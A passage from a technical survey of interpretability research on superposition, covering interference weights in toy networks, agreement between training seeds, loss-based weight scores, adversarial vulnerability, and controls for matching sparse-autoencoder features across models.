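The histogram of the trained weights has a tall peak around zero and a much smaller group of larger values. Olah and colleagues coloured each weight by $\Delta L$ to separate real weights from interference, and set the plot beside the 2023 histogram of logit weights for the Hebrew feature. The shapes are similar, but the toy histogram pools the weights of all the features, while the Hebrew histogram covers one feature and is coloured by whether each token fits the researchers' interpretation of it.

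They then trained a second network from a different seed, which changed both its starting weights and its training inputs. A scatter plot of the two sets of weights shows a cloud in which the two networks' weights are independent, and a group of real weights that are clearly positive in both. Bricken and colleagues had found the same shape for Arabic script. If 1% of the entries are wanted weights of 1 and the rest are independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.20, the formula from the 2023 section gives a correlation of about 0.20, compared with 0.23 for the Arabic pair. The two numbers are close partly by luck, since the correlation depends on how many tokens a feature favours.

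The toy experiment improves on the 2023 comparison because its features are inputs the researchers chose. They did not have to find these features with a sparse autoencoder or match them between models, so the inaccurate directions and split features that complicate the 2023 plots cannot have produced the toy model's cloud. A narrow bottleneck is therefore enough to produce the pattern, although dictionary errors may also contribute to the transformers' clouds.

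One weakness of the analogy is that Olah and colleagues deliberately stopped training early, because the undertrained networks looked more like the transformers. With further training, the real weights agreed perfectly between seeds, and the interference became more structured but still differed. The two 2023 transformers were each trained on 100 billion tokens, so it isn't obvious that an undertrained toy is the right comparison.

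### A second seed for the four-feature network

The four-feature network is small enough to show exactly what a correlation between seeds measures. The first seed pairs feature 1 with 2 and feature 3 with 4. A second seed might pair 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 instead. The two tables of virtual weights are

$$U_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \mathbf{-1} & 0 & 0 \\ \mathbf{-1} & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & \mathbf{-1} \\ 0 & 0 & \mathbf{-1} & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & \mathbf{-1} & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & \mathbf{-1} \\ \mathbf{-1} & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \mathbf{-1} & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

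The four wanted weights on the diagonal agree exactly, and no entry is −1 in both tables. Over all sixteen entries, each table has a mean of 0 and a sum of squares of 8. Only the diagonal contributes to the sum of products, which is 4, so

$$r = \frac{4}{\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{8}} = 0.5$$

Two networks that do the same job equally well, with identical wanted weights, thus have a correlation of only 0.5.

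Leaving out the diagonal gives the correlation of the interference alone. Each table then has four entries of −1 and eight of 0, with a mean of −1/3. The products are all zero, and subtracting the means gives

$$r = \frac{0 - 12 \times \frac{1}{9}}{4 - 12 \times \frac{1}{9}} = \frac{-4/3}{8/3} = -0.5$$

The correlation is negative only because each network must have four interference weights somewhere, and they are in different places in these two networks. The features can also be paired a third way, 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. If each seed results in one of the three pairings at random, two seeds match a third of the time. The correlation between their interference weights is 1 when they match and −0.5 otherwise, so the average is exactly zero. With 100 features there are far more possible arrangements, and even a single pair of seeds can show almost no correlation.

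Keeping only the entries that are nonzero in both tables would recover the identity matrix from these two seeds, but averaging the tables would not, because the interference weights are never positive and so can't cancel. Even averaging over all three pairings leaves −1/3 in each of the twelve unwanted places. The earlier calculation, in which averaging nine models cut the noise to a third, was for noise with an average of zero.

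### Making wanted and unwanted weights overlap

In the identity network every wanted weight should be 1, so a simple cut-off would separate nearly all of them from the interference. The base64 feature of 2023 had no such gap. Olah and colleagues therefore gave the toy network a less uniform task:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the right weight from input feature $j$ to output feature $i$, and every entry of $v$ is −0.1. A feature no longer has to reproduce itself, so the network needs separate matrices for entering and leaving the bottleneck:

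$$h = W_{\text{down}}\,x, \qquad y' = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}\,h + b), \qquad U = W_{\text{up}} W_{\text{down}}$$

The example in the note represents 128 features in 16 dimensions. $A$ consists of eight blocks of 16 features, with no wanted weights between blocks. Within a block, each entry is nonzero with probability 0.1 (a more general passage in the note says 0.5), and nonzero entries take random values between 0 and 1. About 205 of the 16,384 entries should therefore be nonzero, and a fifth of those should be below 0.2, the typical size of interference in the first network. Each input feature is active 30% of the time, so about 38 features share the 16 dimensions on a typical input.

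Choosing $A$ was difficult because the researchers had four requirements. They wanted real and interference weights to overlap strongly in size. They didn't want two seeds always to arrive at the same best arrangement, since the points in the scatter plot would then all fall on a line. They also didn't want two arrangements that made opposite all-or-nothing choices about each weight. The fourth requirement was that these three conditions still hold when the networks trained to convergence. The block structure helped the seeds reach different arrangements, and the researchers used it to meet the first three requirements but not the fourth.

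The resulting histogram has no gap between real weights and interference. No cut-off by size can separate them, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, later tried to reproduce this network from the description in the note, testing many changes to the settings and code. They matched its behaviour reliably only when they fixed $W_{\text{down}}$ at the start and trained the rest. The network then can't rearrange its input features to reduce harmful overlaps. Stopping the training early has a similar effect because it leaves less time for rearrangement. Realistic-looking interference may therefore require something that prevents the network from packing its features well. Whether large language models have a similar limit is unknown and can't be determined from the toy experiments.

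### Testing cheap scores against the loss

With a network this small, one can compute $\Delta L$ for every weight and use it to test scores that are cheaper to calculate. Olah and colleagues tried four: the size of the weight, the expected attribution (ERA), the target-weighted attribution (TWERA) and the frequency with which both features are active. For the toy network, the frequency is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(x_j > 0)\,\mathbf{1}(y'_i > 0)\big]$$

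and doesn't use the weight at all. As an upper limit, they also ranked the weights by $\Delta L$ itself.

They counted a weight as real if its $\Delta L$ was above 0.0001, then measured how well each score picked out the real weights. Precision is the share of selected weights that are real, and recall is the share of real weights that the score selects. An ideal score would keep precision at 100% until recall reached 100%.

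However, recall treats all real weights as equally important, even though missing a weight with a $\Delta L$ of 0.01 is far worse than missing one that barely passes the threshold. Olah and colleagues therefore replaced recall with "loss gain", the sum of $\Delta L$ over the selected weights. For example, if a network has 10 real weights with a $\Delta L$ of 0.01 and another 90 with a $\Delta L$ of 0.0002, a score that finds only the first 10 has a recall of 10%, but it captures 0.100 of the total of 0.118, or 85% of the loss gain. The scores that take little compute looked much more promising by this measure, because the many real weights they miss tend to matter little.

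The toy network only partly tests ERA and TWERA, which Ameisen and colleagues had used to discount connections between features that never fire together. In the 128-feature network, any two inputs are both active on 9% of examples, so an output that ever fires will overlap with nearly every input. The network therefore has almost no equivalent of the large but unused weights in 18L. Its inputs are also independent of one another, unlike many features in real text, which could make the frequency score look better in the toy network than it would in a language model.

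Adding up the effects of single weights can also miss interactions between them. For example, an output that should stay at zero may have one weight pushing it up by 0.5 and two others each pushing it down by 0.5 on the same inputs. Removing either negative weight leaves the output at zero, so both have a $\Delta L$ of 0 and appear irrelevant, but removing both wrongly raises the output to 0.5. Arora and colleagues criticise the 2025 test for ignoring such interactions. Their own test kept the highest-ranked weights, set all the others to zero together and measured the loss of the remaining model.

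They compared the four low-compute scores with two methods that use the gradient of the loss. Expected Gradients multiplies each weight by the gradient at randomly chosen points between the network with its weights removed and the intact network. Matryoshka attribution, their own method, learns a score for every weight. At each training step it draws a random number $k$, applies a soft mask that favours the $k$ highest-scoring weights, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The ranking therefore has to work whether the mask keeps a few weights or nearly all of them.

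Both methods did far better than the scores that take little compute, even on the measures from the 2025 note. When Arora and colleagues plotted precision against $\Delta L$, both methods came close to the ranking by $\Delta L$. In the joint-removal test, the best version of Matryoshka attribution also ranked the interference weights by how much harm they did. Removing the weights it ranked most harmful lowered the loss below the full network's, as expected if many of them were harmful.

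The comparison gives the learned method an advantage, because that method trains on much the same quantity that the joint-removal test measures. Both gradient-based methods also use information about the loss that the low-compute scores don't use. Still, the result shows that the low-compute scores could be considerably better, at least on this toy problem.

### What the exact definitions cost

Both definitions apply in principle to any model, but the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. To find the ideal weights of a large model, researchers would have to store every virtual weight and then train them all on large amounts of text. 18L, with 10 million features, has about 47 trillion virtual weights between layers, which would fill 94 terabytes at two bytes each. Olah and colleagues worry that interpretability will eventually need billions of features,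 and one billion would require about ten thousand times as much storage.

Removing weights one at a time to measure $\Delta L$ avoids the storage problem, but it may need even more computation. At a million ablations per second, 18L would take about a year and a half, and each ablation must be run on enough text to detect a small change in the loss. Masks reduce the storage only if they skip most pairs. In Drori's first version, memory grew with the square of both the dictionary size and the number of layers. He proposed limiting the mask to about 1,000 candidate connections per feature, chosen by how often features fire together. The candidates would then depend on the kind of easily computed score that the exact definitions were supposed to check.

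Olah and colleagues suggest measuring $\Delta L$ for a small number of weights in a large model to check scores that are practical to compute for all the weights. They note that it might be possible to measure $\Delta L$ directly for every weight in a small enough model.

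## Whether interference differs from one model to the next

Keeping the weights that two seeds share removes interference well only if the two models' interference is independent. In the earlier illustration, independent noise pushed about 30 unwanted tokens past the threshold in one model but almost none in both. If the noise in the two models has a correlation of 0.8, about 9 unwanted tokens pass the threshold in both, and if the noise is identical, all 30 do. Training more seeds can't remove interference that every seed shares.

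The Arabic features from 2023 are some evidence that interference is independent between models. Their central cloud of points was round, whereas shared interference would have stretched it along the diagonal. But errors in the two dictionaries may have added independent scatter, which would hide some of what the models had in common.

### What full training does

The toy networks of July 2025 also had nearly independent interference, but Olah and colleagues had to search for settings that produced it, because on some tasks both seeds always led to the same arrangement of features. Interference can therefore be nearly independent, but these experiments don't show how common that is.

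In fully trained networks, interference tends to take only a few values. When each feature was active on 25% of inputs, the features formed pentagons, in which every overlap is about 0.31 or −0.81.

As in the four-feature network, two seeds can have the same values in different places. Interference is therefore independent between seeds only if nothing pushes them all towards the same arrangement. In real data, some features occur together far more often than others, which could push seeds in this way.

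### Features that never occur together

Suppose features $i$ and $j$ have directions of length 1 with a negative overlap $c$. When feature $j$ is active with value $x_j$, it adds $c\,x_j$ to output $i$ before the ReLU. If feature $i$ is silent, the ReLU removes this negative number and the output is correct. If both are active, output $i$ is too low by $|c|\,x_j$, provided it stays above zero. The expected squared error on output $i$ is then

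$$P(\text{both active}) \times c^2 \times \mathbb{E}\big[x_j^2 \mid \text{both active}\big]$$

If the two features never occur together, the probability is zero and the overlap costs nothing, however large it is.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2022 with several networks that stored four features in two dimensions. When the features formed two pairs whose members were never active together, the networks placed the members of each pair in opposite directions. Features that always occurred together tended to end up at right angles, or side by side if there was no room for that. In a larger network that stored two groups of ten co-occurring features in ten dimensions, features overlapped mostly with those in the other group and hardly at all with those in their own.

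Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that comparing two models may not reveal which neurons combine unrelated features. Correlations in the data strongly influence which features share a neuron, so the same unrelated features may be together in both models. If networks combined unrelated features at random, researchers could detect such neurons by checking whether the same combinations recur in a second model.

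In a larger example from the 2025 note, Olah and colleagues made two sets of 100 features, and each input activated two features from one set and none from the other. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them and included very large negative values.

The four-feature network shows how this makes a comparison of seeds fail. As before, each feature is fully active on a fifth of inputs, but now features 1 and 2 never occur together, and neither do 3 and 4. The table gives the expected squared error for each way of placing the features in opposite pairs.

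| Opposite pairs | All features independent | 1 excludes 2, and 3 excludes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

When features are independent, no pairing is better than another, and two seeds will often produce different pairings. With the exclusions, one pairing is perfect. If both seeds lead to that pairing, the two models have identical tables of virtual weights, and the correlation between their interference weights is 1 instead of averaging zero. A test that counts weights as real when the models agree would then accept all four interference weights of −1.

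Ablation gives a different answer, because removing the weight from feature 2 to feature 1 changes no output on this data. The weight therefore has zero helpfulness and is irrelevant. The definition by ideal weights doesn't give a single ideal value, since zero and every negative number work equally well here. Making zero the ideal value would require a small penalty on large weights.

Real networks may not agree this completely. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent, the usual training method, has trouble moving from one arrangement to another, so training from some seeds can get stuck in a worse one.

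### Overlap that helps

Features that occur together can also interfere with each other, and this interference may be useful. Anthropic's May 2023 note on weight superposition suggested that overlap between features always seems harmful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found counterexamples by training the 2022 toy network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The network had to compress this list through a bottleneck and then reconstruct it.

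The network could barely recover the word "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the network's output for "Beatles" explained over half of the variation in whether the word appeared, because related words such as the band members' surnames also raised that output. The other words improved the result in 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles". When related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

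A smaller example shows why seeds would agree on such weights. Suppose two words always appear together and share a single dimension, each with a weight of $1/\sqrt2$. The first output is

$$x'_1 = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$$

which equals 1 when both words are present. The weight of ½ from word 2 to word 1 would be zero in a network that copied each word separately, so comparing the table with the identity matrix would label it interference. But removing it halves the output and raises the loss. Without a ReLU, the best table of virtual weights is a projection onto the directions in which the data vary most. This projection depends only on the data (unless two directions tie), so every fully trained seed would have the same off-diagonal weights.

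In models with a ReLU, Prieto and colleagues found this behaviour mainly when the bottleneck was tight or training penalised large weights. The penalty encourages this behaviour because a projection needs much smaller weights. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, giving every word a direction of length 1 requires squared weights that sum to 10,000, while a projection needs only 1,000. Most words still depended on the ReLU. In a network with 800 dimensions, the researchers classified the 522 most frequent words as recoverable without the ReLU and another 4,073 as needing it.

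### One parameter for two features

A parameter can also be exactly right for two features at once. In the earlier case from Olah and colleagues, a single stored 2 doubles two features that share one dimension as opposites. The virtual weights are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} 2 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

We can still separate the four virtual weights into real structure and interference, since the task requires 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. We can't classify the parameter itself this way, because all four weights come from that one number and no change to it would remove the −2s and leave the 2s.

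Splitting the 2 into a contribution of 1 from each feature doesn't help, because half of each correct weight would then count as leakage from the other feature. Olah and colleagues consider treating the shared number as an indivisible unit, which works in this case. This seems less natural when features overlap at other angles, because their weights are then only partly shared and have different values. They give their 128-feature network as an example.

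### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has changed slightly to make a model fail. For example, an image classifier may label a truck as a car after pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Such attacks often also work on separately trained models, and shared interference might explain why.

Elhage and colleagues suggested how interference could make attacks possible. Superposition lets an attacker change an output through small changes to many unrelated features, whose effects add up. Without it, the attacker can change the output only through its own feature. In the network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, the squared weights into an output total at least 5 on average. Spreading a change of fixed size over all the features in proportion to their weights moves a typical output about $\sqrt5$, or 2.2, times as far as changing its own feature alone, if we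 ignore the ReLU. Four fifths of the squared change goes into unrelated features. In their experiments, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this test with networks of the same size. Vulnerability to adversarial attacks correlated at about 0.99 with the number of features stored per dimension. Training the networks partly on attacked inputs made them less vulnerable and reduced superposition. Vulnerability also depended on how the features were arranged, and it dipped when they formed opposite pairs.

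Gorton and Lewis then examined ResNet18, an image classifier. They could not control its superposition, so they compared versions trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the more resistant versions more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, although a weaker attack hardly changed it. Both measures are indirect, and attacked images might activate more features for other reasons.

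Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether attacks transfer because interference is shared. They trained small networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, with fewer dimensions than classes. To move such a network from class $j$ to class $k$, the best small change to the input is

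$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ carries the input into the bottleneck and $w_k$ is the direction from which the network reads class $k$. Rotating the bottleneck leaves $\delta$ unchanged, just as it leaves virtual weights unchanged. Two seeds therefore have the same weak points if their directions overlap in the same way. Attacks found by a standard search method closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

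The researchers then varied which classes tended to have evidence at the same time. They trained ten seeds for each condition, correlated the overlaps between class directions in every pair of seeds, and measured how often an attack on one seed also worked on another.

| Correlations in the training data | Similarity of overlaps, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity of overlaps, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Attacks that transferred |
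|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Classes linked in pairs | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| All classes linked in a cycle | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

On this task, shared interference makes attacks transfer, and correlations in the data determine how much interference is shared. Without correlations, the classes are interchangeable and similarity should be near zero, so the values of 0.17 and 0.18 suggest that something else also aligns the seeds slightly.

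Stevinson and colleagues compared the overlaps between class directions in image classifiers trained from different seeds, and found correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. Some of this agreement is probably useful, because "cat" and "dog" had similar directions and a picture of a cat is also weak evidence for a dog. When they started from a model already trained on millions of other images, it classified nearly every picture correctly, and the arrangement varied from seed to seed. They conclude that the overlaps had matched across seeds because the models confused the same classes. A language model can't predict every next token correctly, so it may be closer to the classifiers that made shared mistakes. If so, the directions of similar tokens would overlap in the same way in every seed, and the unwanted logit weights caused by that overlap would also recur.

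Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not always the cause. Their own image experiments suggest it may be a minor cause there. Widening the bottleneck fivefold reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The researchers emphasise that robustness to blur and noise did improve, so the vulnerability isn't simply due to low capacity. But if overlap were the main cause, reducing it this much should have helped more. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also cautions that an attack formula doesn't by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

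### Whether interference can be ignored

Olah and colleagues tentatively think that alignment research can ignore interference weights, or at least that these weights matter much less than the real ones. Training didn't select interference weights for any purpose, so an account of what a model has learned to do might not need to include them.

The adversarial results partly support them. An attack works by activating many features in combinations that ordinary data rarely contain, so interference can help an attacker a great deal while having little effect on normal behaviour. This is less reassuring for a system that people will try to manipulate. If interference is shared between seeds, an attacker may not need access to the system, because an attack developed on a similar model could also work on it.

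Interference can also cause failures without an attacker. In the four-feature network with exclusions, the weights of −1 are irrelevant throughout training. If features 1 and 2 later occur together, these weights make the network output zero for both. Someone ablating them on the training data would have classified them as safe to ignore.

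## 2025 and 2026: similarities and differences that mislead

Shared interference can produce similar weights in two models even when those weights are unnecessary in both. The comparison method can also make unrelated parts look similar, or hide the similarity between parts that do the same job. Studies from 2025 and 2026 documented several of these errors, and others follow from simple arithmetic.

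### The best of 4,096 candidates

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues searched 4,096 features in transformer B for the best match to each feature in transformer A. A search like this returns a match with a positive correlation even if none of the candidates is related to the feature.

As an illustration, suppose the activations in both models are pure noise. Over $n$ independent positions, the correlation between two unrelated features is roughly normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. The largest of 4,096 standard normal numbers is about 3.6 on average, so the best match has an expected correlation of about

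$$\frac{3.6}{\sqrt n}$$

For the 512 neurons of the same transformer, the 3.6 becomes 3.0.

| Independent positions | Best of 512 | Best of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Even with only 100 positions, the larger pool adds just 0.06, so chance matches can't explain the gap between the medians, 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons.

The 2023 comparison used nearly 41 million positions. If these were independent, the best match expected by chance would have a correlation below 0.001. But a feature that fires on one token in a million fires only about 41 times in that sample, perhaps in a handful of documents. Any other feature specific to one of those documents will correlate with it. A rare feature can therefore have very few effectively independent positions, so its best match is much more suspect than a common feature's.

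The simplest control is to choose the partner on half of the documents and compute the correlation on the other half. If the first correlation was due only to chance, the second will be zero on average. The split should be by document, because neighbouring positions within a document resemble each other.

### How far random logit weights agree

Bricken and colleagues paired features by their activations, so the search didn't inflate the Arabic pair's logit-weight correlation of 0.23. Whether 0.23 is high still depends on how strongly two random lists of logit weights would correlate. If the weights were independent across 50,000 tokens, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 0.004, and 0.23 would be about fifty times that. But they are not independent, because each feature's logit weights all come from one direction in a narrow residual stream.

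We can calculate the spread for random directions. Let $C_A$ be model A's unembedding matrix after subtracting the average token's vector, so that every list of logit weights has a mean of zero. A random direction $g$ in A then has logit weights $C_A g$, and an unrelated random direction $h$ in B has logit weights $C_B h$. If the entries of $g$ and $h$ are independent standard normal numbers, the top of the correlation formula is

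$$(C_A g)^\top (C_B h) = g^\top C_A^\top C_B\, h$$

which averages zero. Its variance is the sum of the squared entries of $C_A^\top C_B$. We can write this sum as $\text{tr}(G_A G_B)$, where $G_A = C_A C_A^\top$, $G_B = C_B C_B^\top$ and tr adds up the diagonal. Each $G$ is a centred Gram matrix, a token-by-token table of the dot products between unembedding vectors. The squared length of $C_A g$ averages $\text{tr}\,G_A$, and likewise for B. Using these averages in place of the actual lengths gives

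$$\text{spread of } r \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{tr}(G_A G_B)}{\text{tr}\,G_A\;\text{tr}\,G_B}}$$

If the two unembeddings span unrelated parts of vocabulary space, this is about 1 over the square root of the vocabulary size, as it would be for independent tokens. If both span the same $d$ dimensions evenly, each $G$ is a multiple of the same projection. The numerator is then proportional to $d$ and the denominator to $d^2$, so the square root of the fraction is $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.088 for the 128-dimensional transformers of 2023.

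These figures are illustrative, but they affect how strong a correlation of 0.23 looks. In the second case, it is only 2.6 standard deviations from zero. Two seeds probably fall between the extremes, since both have to learn the same relations between tokens. If one unembedding were an exact rotation of the other, the two Gram matrices would be identical. The separate group of Arabic tokens in the plot is therefore much stronger evidence than the correlation. By the same reasoning, a correlation of −0.1 needs no explanation. If researchers chose partners by logit weights instead of activations, the best of 4,096 unrelated features could reach a correlation of about 0.3, which is higher than the Arabic pair's.

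### Common and rare tokens

The spread is even wider if the unembeddings share one dominant direction. If a single direction accounts for 10% of the variance in both models and the rest is divided evenly among the other 127, the formula gives a spread of 0.13 instead of 0.088.

Token frequency could easily produce such a direction. Let $x$ be the final residual stream at some position and $p_k$ the probability the model assigns to token $k$. Gradient descent moves token $k$'s unembedding vector towards $x$ when the token comes next, and away from $x$ in proportion to $p_k$ when it doesn't. Rare tokens receive nearly all their updates from the second case, so their vectors should drift in similar directions.

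*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work that fits this account. Zhou and colleagues (2021) found that rare words occupy less diverse regions of the embedding space of BERT, an older language model. Pinto and colleagues (2024) found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, disproportionately affects rare tokens, and that the average training loss does not reveal this. Both findings concern single models, so it remains an open question how much token frequency contributes to agreement between seeds.

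It might contribute a lot. Suppose half the vocabulary is common, and two unrelated features both favour common tokens over rare ones by one standard deviation of the noise. The formula from the 2023 comparison gives

$$r = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1^2}{1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1^2} = 0.20$$

This is nearly the correlation of the Arabic pair, from features that share only a mild preference for common tokens.

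A good control is to correlate each feature's logit weights with those of features in the other model that are not its partner. These mismatched pairs share the same unembeddings and token frequencies, so their correlations show how much agreement to expect from those two factors alone. One can remove the effect of frequency alone by subtracting from each logit weight the average for tokens of similar frequency. Frequency also correlates with other token properties. Makou and colleagues note that rare tokens tend to be longer and more often capitalised, so in their own experiments they used only lowercase words and matched word lengths between frequency groups.

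### Networks with random weights

A reliable match may still reflect the text rather than anything the models learned. The shuffled transformer of 2023 raised this worry for one small model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on each trained model and on three random versions of it. Two versions had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of them kept the trained embedding and unembedding. The third was the model before its first training step. As a control, they also ran the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by fresh noise every time the token appeared.

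A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to judge which tokens each feature fires on. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Measures of reconstruction quality were often similar too. In the smallest models, the description scores separated the trained and random versions more clearly. Heap and colleagues write that automated scores had also separated the two in the one-layer transformers of 2023. That is true of the logit-weight test, but on the activation test the shuffled model had a higher median score than the trained one.

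One measure, the entropy of each feature's activation across different tokens, did separate the trained models from the random ones. Entropy is zero for a feature that fires on a single token and rises as activation spreads more evenly over many. In the trained models it increased with depth, as expected if later layers compute more abstract features. In the random models, features at every depth mostly fired on one token or a few. Heap and colleagues present entropy as a rough, indirect indicator of abstractness.

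Part of the reason may be that random weights preserve structure in their input. If the input is a sparse mixture of features, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is the same sparse list $z$ with new directions. A dictionary trained on $Wx$ can therefore recover features that the network did nothing to create. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random MLP layers make their outputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

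Two random networks reading the same text should therefore match well on single-token features. Comparing the agreement between two trained models with the agreement between two random versions, matched in the same way, would show how much of it comes from training. For logit weights, a fairer control uses random networks that keep the trained unembeddings, because this also keeps the effects of token frequency. Two fully random unembeddings have unrelated Gram matrices, so almost any agreement would look significant by comparison.

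*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the dictionary. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The results below are for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Score | Fully trained | Decoder near its random start |
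|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons across models and types of frozen dictionary. They were significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 comparisons and at editing facts in 20. Measuring reconstruction can therefore identify a poor dictionary, although in Heap and colleagues' experiments it often failed to identify a random transformer.

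The second column of the table is worrying for logit weights. If a direction has a cosine of 0.8 to its random start, 64% of its squared length lies along that start ($0.8^2 = 0.64$). Logit weights are computed from the decoder, so most of their variation would come from the dictionary's seed, even while the feature's activations still looked meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues imposed this limit, and an ordinary dictionary can move further from its start. But their result shows that good activation scores do not rule out dictionary error as a source of the cloud in the 2023 plots.

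They also tested dictionaries on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. These three types still explained about 71% of the variance. Two dictionaries could therefore match well on frequent features while both missing most of the rest.

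### Matching dictionaries in rotated spaces

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a May 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, reports that directions from one seed match directions from another. This is unexpected because two seeds have unrelated coordinates in their residual streams. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on each of nine Pythia-70m seeds and paired decoder directions by cosine similarity. At the middle layers, the average best match was between 0.91 and 0.93.

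Yet a dictionary from one seed failed completely on another. McCann measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. Between seeds, the mean at each point in the network ranged from 0.75 down to −2.11, where the squared error is more than three times the variance. McCann then fitted a rotation to the activations of the two seeds:

$$R = \arg\min_{O}\; \lVert A_N O - A_0 \rVert$$

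Here $A_0$ and $A_N$ contain the two models' activations on the same text, and $O$ can be any orthogonal matrix. After this rotation, the same dictionary explained between 0.85 and 0.99 of the variance. Without it, someone might have concluded that the models had different features.

McCann concludes that decoder similarity is real but covers only half of what a dictionary does, because the encoders read from rotated spaces. However, a rotation also moves decoder directions. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044. The highest cosine among 4,096 unrelated directions, the size of these dictionaries, should then be about 0.16. If the rotation between the seeds is as random as McCann says, a similarity above 0.9 can't come from the models.

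The similarity of 0.92 could come from the dictionaries, if both started from the same random decoder and training moved each direction only slightly. If each trained direction has a cosine of $c$ with the shared starting direction and the two movements are unrelated, the cosine between the trained directions is $c^2$, so a similarity of 0.92 requires $c$ to be about 0.96. Korznikov and colleagues observed this kind of slow movement. After 5% of training, one of their autoencoders already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved. McCann's Pythia dictionaries also had little training data. Training and evaluation together used 65,536 positions per seed, compared with billions in 2023.

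These numbers suggest that the dictionaries started from the same weights, which is easy to test. One could apply a known random rotation to a single model's activations and train a second dictionary on them from the same starting weights as the first. If the two dictionaries' decoder directions still matched at 0.9, the similarity would have to come from the starting weights. Using different starting weights for each seed would remove the problem.

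Good reconstruction after rotation is also weaker evidence than it looks. In McCann's smaller experiment, which used a two-layer transformer trained on bracket sequences, the dictionaries explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. For activations from another seed, they explained 0.976 to 0.990 after rotation. Aligning the covariances may therefore be enough to produce most of the recovery, whether or not individual features correspond. Measuring how well each feature's activations correlate is a stricter test. In Pythia-70m, that correlation averaged 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer.

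In a blog post about the paper, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), McCann asks readers to give the most scrutiny to the claim that the rotations are uniformly random. The evidence is that their eigenvalues fit the expected distribution, with a p-value of about 1.000. The test assumes that eigenvalues are independent, but those of a random rotation repel one another and are very evenly spaced, which pushes the p-value towards 1. Even a perfect fit would give no information about the directions in which the rotation acts. Random rotations are plausible anyway, since each seed starts from its own random weights.

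The paper also cites Bricken and colleagues as reporting decoder similarities in the high 0.9s, but they matched features by activation correlation, which a rotation between the models does not affect.

### Different circuits for the same job

Makou and colleagues studied the opposite error, in which two descriptions look different but the mechanism is the same. In their copying task, the model reads something like "A B C D", then some unrelated tokens, then "A B C", and should predict "D". They divided tokens into four groups by frequency and added a mixed control group. They then looked for the circuit that does the copying in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They defined the circuit as the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that preserves the behaviour. Three runs per group in each model gave 75 circuits.

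The search removes one connection $e$ at a time from the current circuit $C$. The removal is permanent if the circuit's output probabilities stay close enough to those of the full model:

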